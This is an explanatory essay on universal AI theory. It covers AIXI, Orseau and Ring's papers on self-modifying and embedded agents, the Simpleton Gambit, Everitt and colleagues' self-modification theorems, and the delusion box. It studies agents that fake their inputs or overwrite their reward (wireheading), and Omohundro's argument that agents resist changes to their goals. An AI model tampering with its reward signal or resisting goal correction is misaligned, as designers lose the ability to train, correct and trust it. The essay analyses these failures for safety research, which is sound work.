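# Space-Time Embedded Intelligence and Mortal Agents: Orseau and Ring's Theory and MIRI's Embedded Agency

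## What is universal AI, and what does it assume about the agent?

Universal artificial intelligence (universal AI) is the mathematical theory of an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any computable environment without knowing in advance which one it is in. The theory centers on an agent called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in a series of papers that led to a 2005 book. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a precise reference point for how an agent would learn and plan with unlimited computing power.

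AIXI is outside the world it acts on. It sends actions in and gets observations back, and nothing that happens in the world can damage its program, alter its memories or slow its thinking. A program on a real computer has no such protection. In 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published four papers that removed these protections until the agent was part of the environment and computed by it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the safety of advanced AI, worked on much the same problem in other ways, and in 2018 they named it embedded agency.

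### The people and the papers

Orseau was an associate professor at AgroParisTech in Paris. According to the biography in MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, his goal was a practical theory of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Ring worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano, Switzerland. He mainly studied continual learning, the question of what algorithm to give an agent at the start so that it keeps improving forever without further help. On his web page, Ring (2016) describes his work with Orseau as being about "the safety of infinitely powerful AI (and not-quite-so-powerful AI)".

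All four papers appeared at the AGI conferences, an annual series that the AGI Conference describes as the only major one devoted wholly to systems with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. Google hosted the 2011 meeting in Mountain View. According to dblp's *AGI 2011*, the proceedings open with Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* and Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The AGI Conference records that the pair won that year's $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. At the 2012 meeting in Oxford, Orseau and Ring presented *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* and *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), and won the Kurzweil Award for Best AGI Idea. IIIM (2014), an Icelandic AI institute, reports that they shared the award with its own researchers, who won for a design of attention mechanisms.

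Hutter worked at the Australian National University, where his collaborators did the work closest to Orseau and Ring's. In his 2012 survey of the field, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain let loose in society, and asked whether it would take drugs, kill itself or manipulate its teachers. He thought many such questions "essentially unexplored" and credited Orseau and Ring's two 2011 papers with some semi-formal answers. Orseau later wrote with Hutter and with Tor Lattimore. MIRI started from a problem statement. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares asked how an agent could infer from its sensory data a universe that contains and computes the agent, and how it could then pursue goals in that universe.

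### Observations, programs and weights

In universal AI, an agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image. In the reward-driven version, the environment also returns a number, the reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the reward might be +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 on every other move. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far.

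The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it needs a list of candidates and a starting degree of belief in each. Universal AI takes the widest list that makes mathematical sense, every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives simpler candidates a higher starting belief. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program) print $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than that will print it. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every $x$, which is one reason AIXI is a theoretical ideal rather than a practical design.

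Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a theory of prediction in 1964. In Solomonoff's prior, a program $q$ that is $|q|$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-|q|}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. This is the probability of typing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The belief in a whole history $h$ is then the total weight of the programs that would have produced its observations in response to its actions:

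$$\xi(h) := \sum_{q \in Q_h} 2^{-|q|}$$

Here $Q_h$ is the set of programs consistent with $h$. The agent learns by permanently removing from $Q_h$ any program that would have produced a different observation from the one the agent received. It then divides its belief among the remaining programs in proportion to their weights. A common variant counts each environment $\nu$ once, with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of its shortest description. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

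The weights obey Kraft's inequality: if no program is the beginning of another, the sum of $2^{-|q|}$ over all programs is at most one. The sum can be less than one, and more probability can be lost over time as programs stop printing. Suppose three programs fit everything the agent has seen, with lengths of 3, 4 and 4 bits and so weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The 3-bit program will print 0 next, one 4-bit program will print 1, and the other is stuck in an endless loop and will never print again. The next observation is then 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is assigned to no observation. No general method can tell in advance which programs will loop, so theorists use semimeasures, which are probability assignments whose total may be less than one.

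### How AIXI chooses an action

Beliefs alone do not pick an action. For that the agent also needs a score for each possible future and a rule for looking ahead. Ring and Orseau write the rule in three lines, which cover AIXI and all its relatives:

$$a_h := \arg\max_{a \in A} \; v_{t_h}(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) := \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) := w(t,|h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a \in A} v_t(ha)$$

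$A$ is the set of possible actions and $O$ the set of possible observations. The history so far is $h$, with length $|h|$ in cycles, so the present time is $t_h = |h|+1$. Adding an action $a$ to the history gives $ha$, and then adding an observation $o$ gives $hao$. The prior $\rho$ represents the agent's beliefs, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability the agent assigns to observing $o$ after $ha$. The utility function $u$ scores a history between 0 and 1. The horizon function $w(t,k)$ sets how much a score at time $k$ matters to an agent deciding at time $t$. The value $v_t$ is the total weighted utility the agent expects if it acts as well as it can from there on.

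The first line picks the action with the highest value. The second averages over how the environment might respond. The third adds the score for the present moment to the value of the best next action, which is calculated by applying the second line again, one cycle later. The subscript $t$ stays fixed throughout, so the agent evaluates the whole future from the current time.

AIXI is the case in which $\rho$ is Solomonoff's $\xi$ and the utility is the latest reward. Hutter writes it out in one line, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles that is now in cycle $k$:

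$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$U$ is the universal computer, $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$, and $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$. The inner sum is the prior, the bracket is the total reward still to come, and the alternating maxima and sums come from unrolling the recursion.

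Suppose an agent has two levers and believes that only two programs could be its environment, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. Under both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 0 under the short program and 1 under the long one. The programs' weights are $2^{-3} = 4/32$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$, so the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the short program and 0.2 to the long one.

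If only the next reward counts, the left lever is worth 0.5 and the right lever $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, so the agent pulls left. If the next five rewards count, pulling left every time is worth 2.5. Pulling right once reveals which program is true. With probability 0.2 the agent finds the better lever and collects 5, and with probability 0.8 it loses one reward, goes back to the left lever and collects 2. The expected total is $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.6$, so the agent experiments. At four rewards the two plans tie at 2.0. In general, experimenting is better when the number of rewards ahead exceeds the ratio of the two weights, which is 4 here. If the long program had 6 bits instead of 5, the ratio would be 8, and the agent would need more than eight rewards ahead to try the right lever.

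An agent that plans less far ahead pulls the left lever forever. Both programs predict the same payment for that lever, so the agent never rules either one out and never learns what it has missed. AIXI itself sums over infinitely many programs, but the trade-off is the same.

### Four agents that share one recursion

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in $u$ and $w$. The reinforcement-learning agent, which is the AIXI type, receives a reward in each observation, and its utility is that reward, $u(h) = r_{|h|}$. Its horizon function $w$ counts every step equally up to a constant $m$ steps ahead and ignores later steps. This window moves forward with the agent, whereas Hutter's $m$ marks a fixed end of life.

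The goal-seeking agent's utility function is 1 at the moment its observations show that it has reached its goal and 0 at every other time. The agent can reach the goal only once. Its horizon function, $w(t,k) = 2^{t-k}$, halves the value of success with each step of delay. If the toy agent's goal is to see a payment of 1, it pulls the right lever at once, because pulling it now has an expected value of 0.2 and pulling it one step later has an expected value of 0.1.

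The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. It guesses the observation with the highest probability under the prior, and it uses the same window as the reinforcement learner. On the toy levers, it always pulls the left one, because the left lever's reward is certain, while the first pull of the right lever has a 0.2 chance of a wrong guess.

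The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite goal. Its utility is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, minus the probability of the history. Since $\rho(h)$ falls only when programs are ruled out, the agent maximises its utility by eliminating as many wrong hypotheses as possible. In the toy case, pulling the left lever leaves $\rho(h)$ at 5/32, while pulling the right lever lowers it to 4/32 or 1/32, depending on which program remains. An agent that maximises its utility at the next step therefore pulls right. Ring and Orseau's own version counts only the utility exactly $m$ steps ahead.

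Under that definition, utilities are negative, because each is minus a probability, but Ring and Orseau say that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to every score brings it into that range, and doesn't change the agent's preferences as long as the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to one. Noise is a more serious problem. In the MIRI interview, Orseau says that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, because it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. The paper he was then finishing with Lattimore and Hutter extended the idea to random environments.

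Each of the four agents also has an informed version, which Ring and Orseau mark with the letter $\mu$. This version already knows the true environment and uses it, in place of $\rho$, to predict the consequences of its actions. It has nothing to learn, so its behaviour is optimal by definition. In several arguments, they establish what the informed version does and then claim that the learning agent will come to do the same.

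### What AIXI takes for granted

The recursion does not represent the agent's own program. The environment $q$ receives only the agent's actions, so no event inside $q$ can change the code that chooses them. In the third line, the agent takes a maximum over actions at every future step, which assumes that the same undamaged maximiser will make every later choice. A robot that expects somebody to reprogram it tomorrow cannot use this formula to predict what tomorrow's version will do.

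A second assumption is that the history $h$ records what really happened. Hutter states that AIXI stores its entire interaction history and has perfect memory. No entry can go missing, and nobody can insert a false one.

The third assumption is that the agent computes its action outside the environment, in no time, while the environment waits. The theory needs this because the sum over programs has infinitely many terms, some of which belong to programs that never finish. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, which means that a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but could never confirm that it had settled. Orseau and Ring conclude in the space-time paper that an agent built to this definition "would compute forever, never taking any action at all".

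Versions of AIXI that can run on a real machine don't need infinite computation, but they still separate the agent from its environment. One approximation learned Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules, and it also models a world that it interacts with only through an interface. Orseau and Ring point out that even Hutter's time- and length-limited version of AIXI cannot, in principle, predict that humans will update its source code. The same separation appears in Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which scores agents by their performance across all computable environments, and in Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which concerns the best program that a given machine can run.

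Orseau and Ring compare this set-up with dualism in the philosophy of mind, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. Orseau does not think this makes the standard framework useless. In the MIRI interview, he says a dualistic agent can foresee being "killed" in one sense. If its body belongs to the environment, it can predict that a falling anvil will crush its sensors and limbs, and that it will receive no reward afterwards. The framework is quite safe as long as the skull never breaks, the brain never ages, and drugs, heat and magnetic fields never affect it. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may compute differently from how it expects to, and its plans will then rely on a false forecast of its own behaviour. Orseau adds that source code is easier to tamper with than a brain, and he expects future AGIs to face a gigantic number of tampering attempts.

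AIXI's designers must also trust that the reward or the observation reflects what they meant it to reflect, an assumption that does not appear in the formula. Ring and Orseau challenge it in the second 2011 paper with the delusion box, a mechanism through which the agent can set its own observations. The table shows which assumptions each of the four papers drops.

| Paper | Assumption dropped | Still out of the world's reach |
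|---|---|---|
| *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011) | The code is fixed and hidden: now the agent can rewrite it and the environment can read it | Memory and computation; the environment cannot write the code |
| *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) | The environment cannot write the code, and the agent cannot set its own observations | Memory and computation |
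| *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) | The memory is perfect: now the environment can alter it | Code and computation |
| *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) | Code and memory are safe, and an outside computer runs the agent | Only the utility and horizon functions, which score the history |

The memory paper leaves the agent's code unaltered because Orseau and Ring wanted to study altered memories in isolation. In the second 2011 paper, the code is already inside the environment, but an infinitely fast outside device, which Ring and Orseau call an oracle, still runs it.

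## Would an agent that can rewrite its own code do so?

AIXI's formula does not allow the agent's program to change. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) gave an AIXI-like agent the ability to modify its own code. The environment can read the code but not change it, so only the agent can modify its program. They asked whether a reward-driven, goal-seeking, prediction-seeking or knowledge-seeking agent would choose to modify itself to its own detriment.

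### An agent that writes its next program

In this model the agent is the text of a program. Once per cycle, an outside oracle runs the text on the history and outputs a pair, $a = \langle a^e, c' \rangle$, where $a^e$ is an ordinary action and $c'$ is the text of the program that the oracle will run in the next cycle. To stay unchanged, an agent outputs its own text again. The environment receives the whole pair, so the next observation can depend on both the action and the new program.

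Ring and Orseau give the value calculation for such agents in the companion paper, for a more general case in which the environment can also write the code. There, the next program arrives as part of the observation. Without write access, the next program is always the agent's own $c'$, and the calculation reduces to:

$$a_h := \arg\max_{a \in A} \; v_{t_h}(h, a)$$

$$v_t(h, a) = \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\, w(t,|h'|)\, u(h') + v_t(h', c'(h')) \,\big]$$

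Here $h' = hao$ is the history one cycle later, and $c'(h')$ is the pair that the new program would output if the oracle ran it on $h'$. The maximum appears only in the first line, so for every later step the agent calculates what its chosen program would do, even if that is a poor choice. If that program would write another one, the calculation then follows the new one.

In the two-lever example with five rewards ahead, an agent that keeps its own program tries the right lever once and expects a total reward of 2.6, as before. It expects 2.5 if it rewrites itself to always pull left, and 1 if it rewrites itself to always pull right. It also expects 2.6 from a short program that tries the right lever once and then stays with whichever lever gave more reward, so it is indifferent between that program and its own.

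No rewrite does better than 2.6. More generally, a perfect maximiser already does at least as well as any program that could replace it, provided the environment responds only to the agent's ordinary actions and the agent will keep weighing future rewards in the same proportions.

Some of Ring and Orseau's agents break the condition about weights, because their window moves forward with them. Suppose the reward-driven agent's window covers the present step and the next two. In step 2 the agent will choose between a reward of 0.5 in step 3 and a reward of 1 in step 4, and all other rewards are zero. In step 1 the window ends at step 3, so only the 0.5 counts. By step 2 the window has reached step 4, and the agent would choose the 1. The step-1 agent can foresee this, because its calculation runs the step-2 program but keeps the step-1 weights. It therefore replaces itself in step 1 with a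 program that will take the 0.5, and ends up with 0.5 instead of 1. The conflict doesn't arise with weights that shrink by a constant factor per step, like the goal-seeking agent's, because the relative weight of any two future steps never changes.

### The Simpleton Gambit

An environment that reads the agent's code gives it a different reason to change. In Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent very high utility for turning itself into a program that always takes the same action. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit*, the offer is more than the agent could get any other way, and a utility-maximising agent would accept it.

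Suppose a reward-driven agent receives 0.6 per step with its current program, would receive 1 per step as a simpleton, and counts reward over the next 100 steps. Keeping its program is worth 60 and becoming a simpleton is worth 100, so it becomes one. Losing its ability to choose doesn't lower the total, because the utility function $u$ depends on the history, not on which program produced the actions.

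The choice also depends on how many steps the agent counts. If the payments stop after 100 steps and the simpleton then gets nothing, an agent that counts 100 steps still accepts. An agent that counts 200 steps declines, because accepting yields 100 and declining yields 120. The two options are equal at about 167 steps.

Now give the agent a job. It sorts parcels into ten bins, and its utility at each step is the share of parcels that it has sorted correctly, currently 0.6. A simpleton drops every parcel into the same bin and gets about one in ten right. The environment makes the same offer as before, a reward signal of 1 a step. An agent that scores the future by reward received still compares 100 with 60 and accepts. An agent that scores the future by its present goal compares 10 with 60 and declines, because the signal has no bearing on where the parcels end up. (This assumes that its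 observations show the parcels truthfully.)

Yampolskiy (2014) lists counterfeiting as a human example of the same gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. Money is meant to track goods and services, but a counterfeiter produces money without providing either. AI researchers call this kind of behavior wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through implanted wires.

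The parcel sorter would accept some gambits, though. Suppose the environment offers to sort all the parcels correctly for as long as the agent remains a simpleton. By the agent's present goal, accepting scores 100 and refusing scores 60, so it should accept. It loses the ability to act, but more parcels are sorted correctly. Whether the gambit is bad for the agent's goal therefore depends on what the environment offers in return, and a designer who wants the parcels sorted would have no complaint about this one.

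The definitions in the companion paper determine what the environment would have to supply for its offer to attract each of the four agents. It would have to give the reward-driven agent a numerical reward and the goal-seeking agent an early success. If the goal-seeking agent would need ten steps to reach its goal and a simpleton would need three, the simpleton's route is 128 times as valuable, because the weights halve with each step. The agent has no later utility to lose, because success comes only once.

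The prediction-seeking agent's guesses come from its prior, not from its actions, so becoming a simpleton doesn't make them worse. A perfectly regular stream of observations would give it maximum utility.

A constant stream of reward has almost no value to the knowledge-seeking agent, because it soon rules out almost no further hypotheses about the environment. To tempt this agent to become a simpleton, the environment would have to show the simpleton more than the agent could learn from its own experiments. This is a much harder offer to make, since the agent would be giving up its means of experimenting.

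### How self-modification makes the agent mortal

Ring and Orseau describe mortality as a result from the self-modification paper. An agent that can rewrite its code can write a program that no longer optimises its utility function, and so can bring about its own end without any enemy, accident or decay.

In the read-only setting, the change is also permanent. The simpleton in the companion paper always outputs the same action together with its own text, so the oracle runs the same program in every later cycle. Only the agent can write the code, so the environment cannot restore the old program, and the agent that would have wanted to restore it no longer exists. Ring and Orseau's next paper introduces environments that can write the code and so can destroy or restore an agent.

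A mistake is serious because the change is permanent. According to the LessWrong entry, an agent that wrongly believes it is facing the gambit ends up with very little reward, because it can no longer act. Let $p$ be the probability that the offer is real, and suppose that a simpleton gets nothing if the offer is false. The expected reward is $100p$ for accepting and 60 for declining, so the agent should accept only if $p$ is above 0.6.

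Compare that with an offer it could try for one step and then abandon. If the offer is real, the agent collects 100. If it isn't, the agent loses one step and then earns $99 \times 0.6 = 59.4$. The trial is worth making whenever

$$100p + 59.4(1-p) > 60,$$

which is true for any $p$ above about 0.015. So the same agent needs 60% confidence for the permanent change and 1.5% for the reversible one. AIXI's exploration is always of the reversible sort as far as its own program is concerned. It may do irreparable damage to the world, but it will still be there to choose the next action.

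The mortal agent can't easily get around this by experiment. It could write a program that takes the simpleton's action for one step and then restores the original code. But that program is not a simpleton, and an environment that reads code can detect the difference and withhold the reward. The agent has to decide from its prior and indirect evidence, without first trying the modification.

### Two models of self-modification

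In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter, all at the Australian National University, treated the question with definitions and theorems. They deliberately overestimated the agent's powers by letting it make any self-modification at any time, because if such an agent doesn't modify itself, one with fewer opportunities won't either.

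In their first model the agent changes its policy. Each action $a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$ combines a world action $\check{a}_t$ with the policy that will choose the next action. Strictly, the action contains only a name for the policy. A policy is a function from histories to actions, so if actions could contain every policy, the set of policies would be larger than itself. So some policies have no name. Program texts are a natural choice of names, and using them gives a model close to Orseau and Ring's.

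Ordinary learning does not count as modification in this model. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how good each action has been and updates it with experience. Its behaviour in a given situation changes, but its policy from complete histories to actions stays fixed. Modification can be accidental and need not involve editing code. Everitt and colleagues include a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, because the damage changes how it acts from then on.

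In their second model, the agent chooses its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, which determines its policy. The agent can still end up with any policy, because every policy is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with that policy and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent could become a simpleton by adopting a utility function that rewards only action 0.

Everitt and colleagues discount future utility by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a utility of 1 at every step forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, and 0.6 at every step is worth 60, the same totals as in the 100-step gambit. For an agent that cannot modify itself, the value of taking action $a_t$ after history $h$ and then following policy $\pi$ is

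$$Q^{\pi}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{e_t}\big[\, u(h a_t e_t) + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h a_t e_t) \,\big],$$

where $e_t$ is the next percept (their word for everything the environment returns), $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation under the agent's beliefs, and $V^{\pi}$ is the value of carrying on with $\pi$ from there. Once the agent can modify itself, the designer has two choices to make. The $u$ can be the present utility function or the one the agent will hold later, and the future actions can come from the present policy or from the policies the agent will really have.

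### Which utility function, and whose future actions?

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility is its latest reward, which depends on legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.6 a step by playing well, and would get 0.1 a step if it stopped caring about chess. In the model, the agent picks a world action and a new utility function together, so it can use the bug and still make a move.

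If the designer scores each future moment with the utility function the agent will hold at that moment, using the bug is worth 100. No policy can do better, because utility never exceeds 1, so the agent rewrites its goal at the first opportunity. This failure cannot occur in the policy model, where the agent's original utility function never changes.

An agent that keeps its present utility function can still go wrong if it assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues call the corresponding forecast the ignorant measure. The agent values using the bug at 60, because it ignores the modification's effect on its policy and expects to keep playing good chess. It also values leaving the bug alone at 60, so it is indifferent and chooses by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. If it uses the bug, it will actually get 10.

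The remaining design evaluates futures with the agent's present utility function and predicts them with what Everitt and colleagues call the realistic measure, in which each future policy chooses its own actions. The agent foresees that a successor that always scores itself 1 will play carelessly. The present utility function assigns 10 to that future and 60 to the one in which the bug is left alone, so the agent leaves it alone.

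An earlier online discussion of utility functions for AIXI-like agents sketched the same design. One participant described an agent that judges future actions and observations by its current utility function, even though it knows it will later choose its actions by a different one, and argued that it would turn down the Simpleton Gambit. Such an agent resembles a set of agents, one for each utility function it might later have, playing a game against one another. The participants found the formulas hard to write down, because the agent has to predict its successor's action separately for every combination of actions and observations that might precede it.

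Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the value function anticipates the consequences of modifications and evaluates them with the current utility function. The chess numbers illustrate the "only if". For the "if", consider an agent whose initial policy is optimal by the realistic calculation. Suppose it chose a successor policy that, judged by the present utility function, would do worse than the present policy after some percept it might receive next. Everitt and colleagues require beliefs that give every percept a probability above zero, so the loss would lower the value of the choice. The agent could have avoided the loss by keeping its present policy, so the choice was not optimal, contrary to the assumption. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

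The agent may still modify itself in ways that don't affect value. For example, it can switch to a faster program that behaves the same way, or adopt a successor that would behave badly only in situations that the agent's actions will never bring about. Because of these exceptions, Everitt and colleagues describe every optimal policy as "essentially" non-modifying.

Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues wanted a much stronger guarantee, that no optimal policy would lead the agent to ruin itself. The ignorant chess agent also has an optimal policy that leaves it unmodified, but it may still ruin itself by following a different policy that is equally optimal.

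They also considered penalizing self-modification in the utility function but decided not to rely on this. Some modifications are useful, such as those that save computation, and it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only the useful ones.

### Does a rational agent protect its goals?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals. An agent that wants something will also want its future self to want it, since that makes success more likely. As Everitt and colleagues report it, the argument implies that such a system will resist changes to its goals even if no one designed it to.

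The 2016 theorems support Omohundro's drive for one kind of agent but not for others. His reasoning describes the realistic agent, which predicts how its successor will behave and judges the result by what it wants now. An agent that scores the future with its future utility function has the opposite tendency, and an ignorant agent is indifferent. Intelligence alone doesn't determine which kind an agent is. A very capable planner with the wrong value function would be better than a mediocre one at finding the bug in the chess interface. The drive depends on how the designer or training process makes the agent evaluate the future, so attributing it to any sufficiently intelligent system seems too strong.

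The Simpleton Gambit raises another difficulty. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs are modification-independent, which means that the next percept can depend on the agent's actions in the world but not on how it has modified itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But Orseau and Ring's environment reads the agent's code, so the next percept can depend on how the agent has modified itself.

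Under the 2016 assumption that the environment cannot read the agent's code, the simpleton gambit fails. An environment that gives a reward of 1 per step to a simpleton that always takes action 0 must give the same reward to an unmodified agent that does so. The agent collects its 100 without changing its code and can stop taking action 0 when the rewards stop. If the environment can read the code, it can reward only a real simpleton. Suppose the parcel sorter's parcels will all reach the right bin if and only if it gives up its program. Then it does best by giving it up. It predicts its successor correctly and judges by its present goal, so it meets both of Everitt and colleagues' conditions and still gives up its program.

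Omohundro's premise is false in this case. The goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self stops pursuing it, because someone else has made that a condition of the deal. Such a deal isn't far-fetched, since an owner who inspects an agent's program and gives more resources to one that is simple enough to check is offering a mild version of it. I don't think this refutes goal preservation, because the agent still acts for its original goal when it accepts, but it does mean that keeping the goal is separate from keeping the program that pursues it.

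Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2007) can rewrite any part of its source code at each time step, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future utility. This requirement rules out careless changes, including the ignorant agent's coin toss between good chess and bad, but it doesn't rule out the gambit. If utility is the reward received and the machine can prove that the offer is real, it can also prove that accepting will increase its utility, because 100 exceeds 60. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would also fake its own inputs if it could.

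Self-reference also limits what an agent can prove about its own successors. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn that if an agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, it may become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes, and that if the reasoning is too weak, the agent may be unable to approve obviously good ones.

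An agent that never alters its goal can still defeat its designer's purpose if the goal depends on a signal the agent can change. Suppose the bug in the chess interface let the agent set its reward instead of its utility function. The realistic agent's utility is its latest reward, so it would foresee a reward of 1 at every step, compare 100 with the bug to 60 without it, and use the bug. Its utility function would be unchanged, and the theorem would still hold. Everitt and colleagues point out that a utility function can depend on the agent's actions as well as on what it receives, which can prevent some manipulation of this kind. For example, a chess agent's utility function could assign no value to any reward that follows a command other than a legal move.

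## What does an agent do when it can fake its inputs and be destroyed?

A chess agent that overwrites its own reward still has the same goal but stops playing chess properly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would end up like this, first among agents with fixed code and then among agents whose code the environment can overwrite. According to LessWrong (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already raised part of this worry when he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not train it through that channel.

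The paper makes seven numbered claims. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments" because they reserve the words theorem and proof for something more rigorous. Three concern only the informed agents, which have nothing to learn.

| Statement | Agent | Claim | Learning or informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward-driven | Uses the delusion box | Learning |
| 2 | Goal-seeking | Uses the delusion box | Learning |
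| 3 | Prediction-seeking | Uses the delusion box | Learning |
| 4 | Knowledge-seeking | Does not use the box consistently | Informed |
| 5 | Survival | Stops exploring in some environments | Learning |
| 6 | Reward-driven | Is equivalent to the survival agent | Informed |
| 7 | Knowledge-seeking | Does not reduce to a survival agent | Informed |

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, where the agent's work is, and a delusion box, which stands between the inner environment and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The inner environment receives $a^e_t$ and returns an observation $o^e_t$. The box runs the program $d_t$ on that observation, and the agent sees the result:

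$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At the start, $d$ is the identity function, which passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment cannot read $d$, so it cannot penalize an agent for using the box. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign a high probability, $P(DB)$, to there being a box.

A reward-driven agent can write a program that replaces the reward with 1, the maximum. If the box exists, this earns 1 per step. If it doesn't, Ring and Orseau credit the attempt with nothing, so it is worth at least $P(DB)$ per step. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of $\bar r$ when it leaves the box alone. They count $\bar r$ only for the case in which the box exists and allow the full 1 for the other case, so leaving the box alone is worth at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB))$. The agent therefore uses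 the box no later than when

$$P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)(1-\bar r), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for an agent that earns no reward without faking its inputs, about 0.67 for one with an average reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 for one with an average reward of 0.9. An agent that already earns a high reward has less to gain from faking, so it needs more confidence.

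These figures are upper limits because the calculation resolves every uncertainty in favor of honest work. If honest work earns a reward of $\bar r$ whether or not there is a box, the agent switches as soon as $P(DB)$ exceeds $\bar r$, which is 0.5 instead of 0.67 in the middle case. If a failed attempt loses no reward, the agent switches at any probability above zero.

The weaker step is the assumption that the agent will have explored. Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring too early. In *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, John Aslanides restates the result that in some environments a Bayes-optimal agent settles on a policy that stays worse than the best one forever. He also gives a theorem by Jan Leike and Hutter that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which the agent sticks to that policy for as long as it expects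 more than some small amount of reward from it. One such policy is never to touch the box, so a reward-driven agent with a badly chosen prior could earn reward all its life without faking its inputs.

The goal-seeking agent has a simpler reason to fake success, because its utility function depends only on its observations. Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest observation sequence that counts as success, and $l$ the number of steps that real success would take. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so faking is worth more than $P(DB)\,2^{-|o^+|}$ and real success is worth less than $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore fakes success when $P(DB) > 2^{|o^+|-l}$. If real success takes 12 steps and faking it takes two observations, the threshold is 1/1024, so the agent will fake success even if it thinks there is only a small chance that it can.

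The argument about the prediction-seeking agent depends on how many mistakes a predictor makes before it settles on the right hypothesis. This is about $-\log_2$ of the hypothesis's starting weight, because each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight. Suppose all environments that contain a box have a combined weight of 1/8, and the true one among them has a weight of $2^{-40}$. The agent needs about three mistakes to conclude that there is a box, but about 40 to identify the true environment. Once it favours the box hypothesis, it can program the box to show an endless row of zeros and never make another mistake.

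With the same numbers, the knowledge-seeker behaves differently because it wants to make the total weight of the surviving hypotheses as low as possible. If it watches its own row of zeros, every environment with a box remains possible and the weight cannot fall below 1/8, whereas studying the inner environment can bring the weight down towards $2^{-40}$, less than one part in a trillion. Statement 4 covers only the informed version of this agent, which forecasts with the true environment. Its utility still uses the original prior, so it goes on collecting evidence for things it already knows. Ring and Orseau say only that they "expect" the learning version to behave the same way. The word "consistently" in their claim also allows occasional use of the box, and an agent might well test it to find out how it works.

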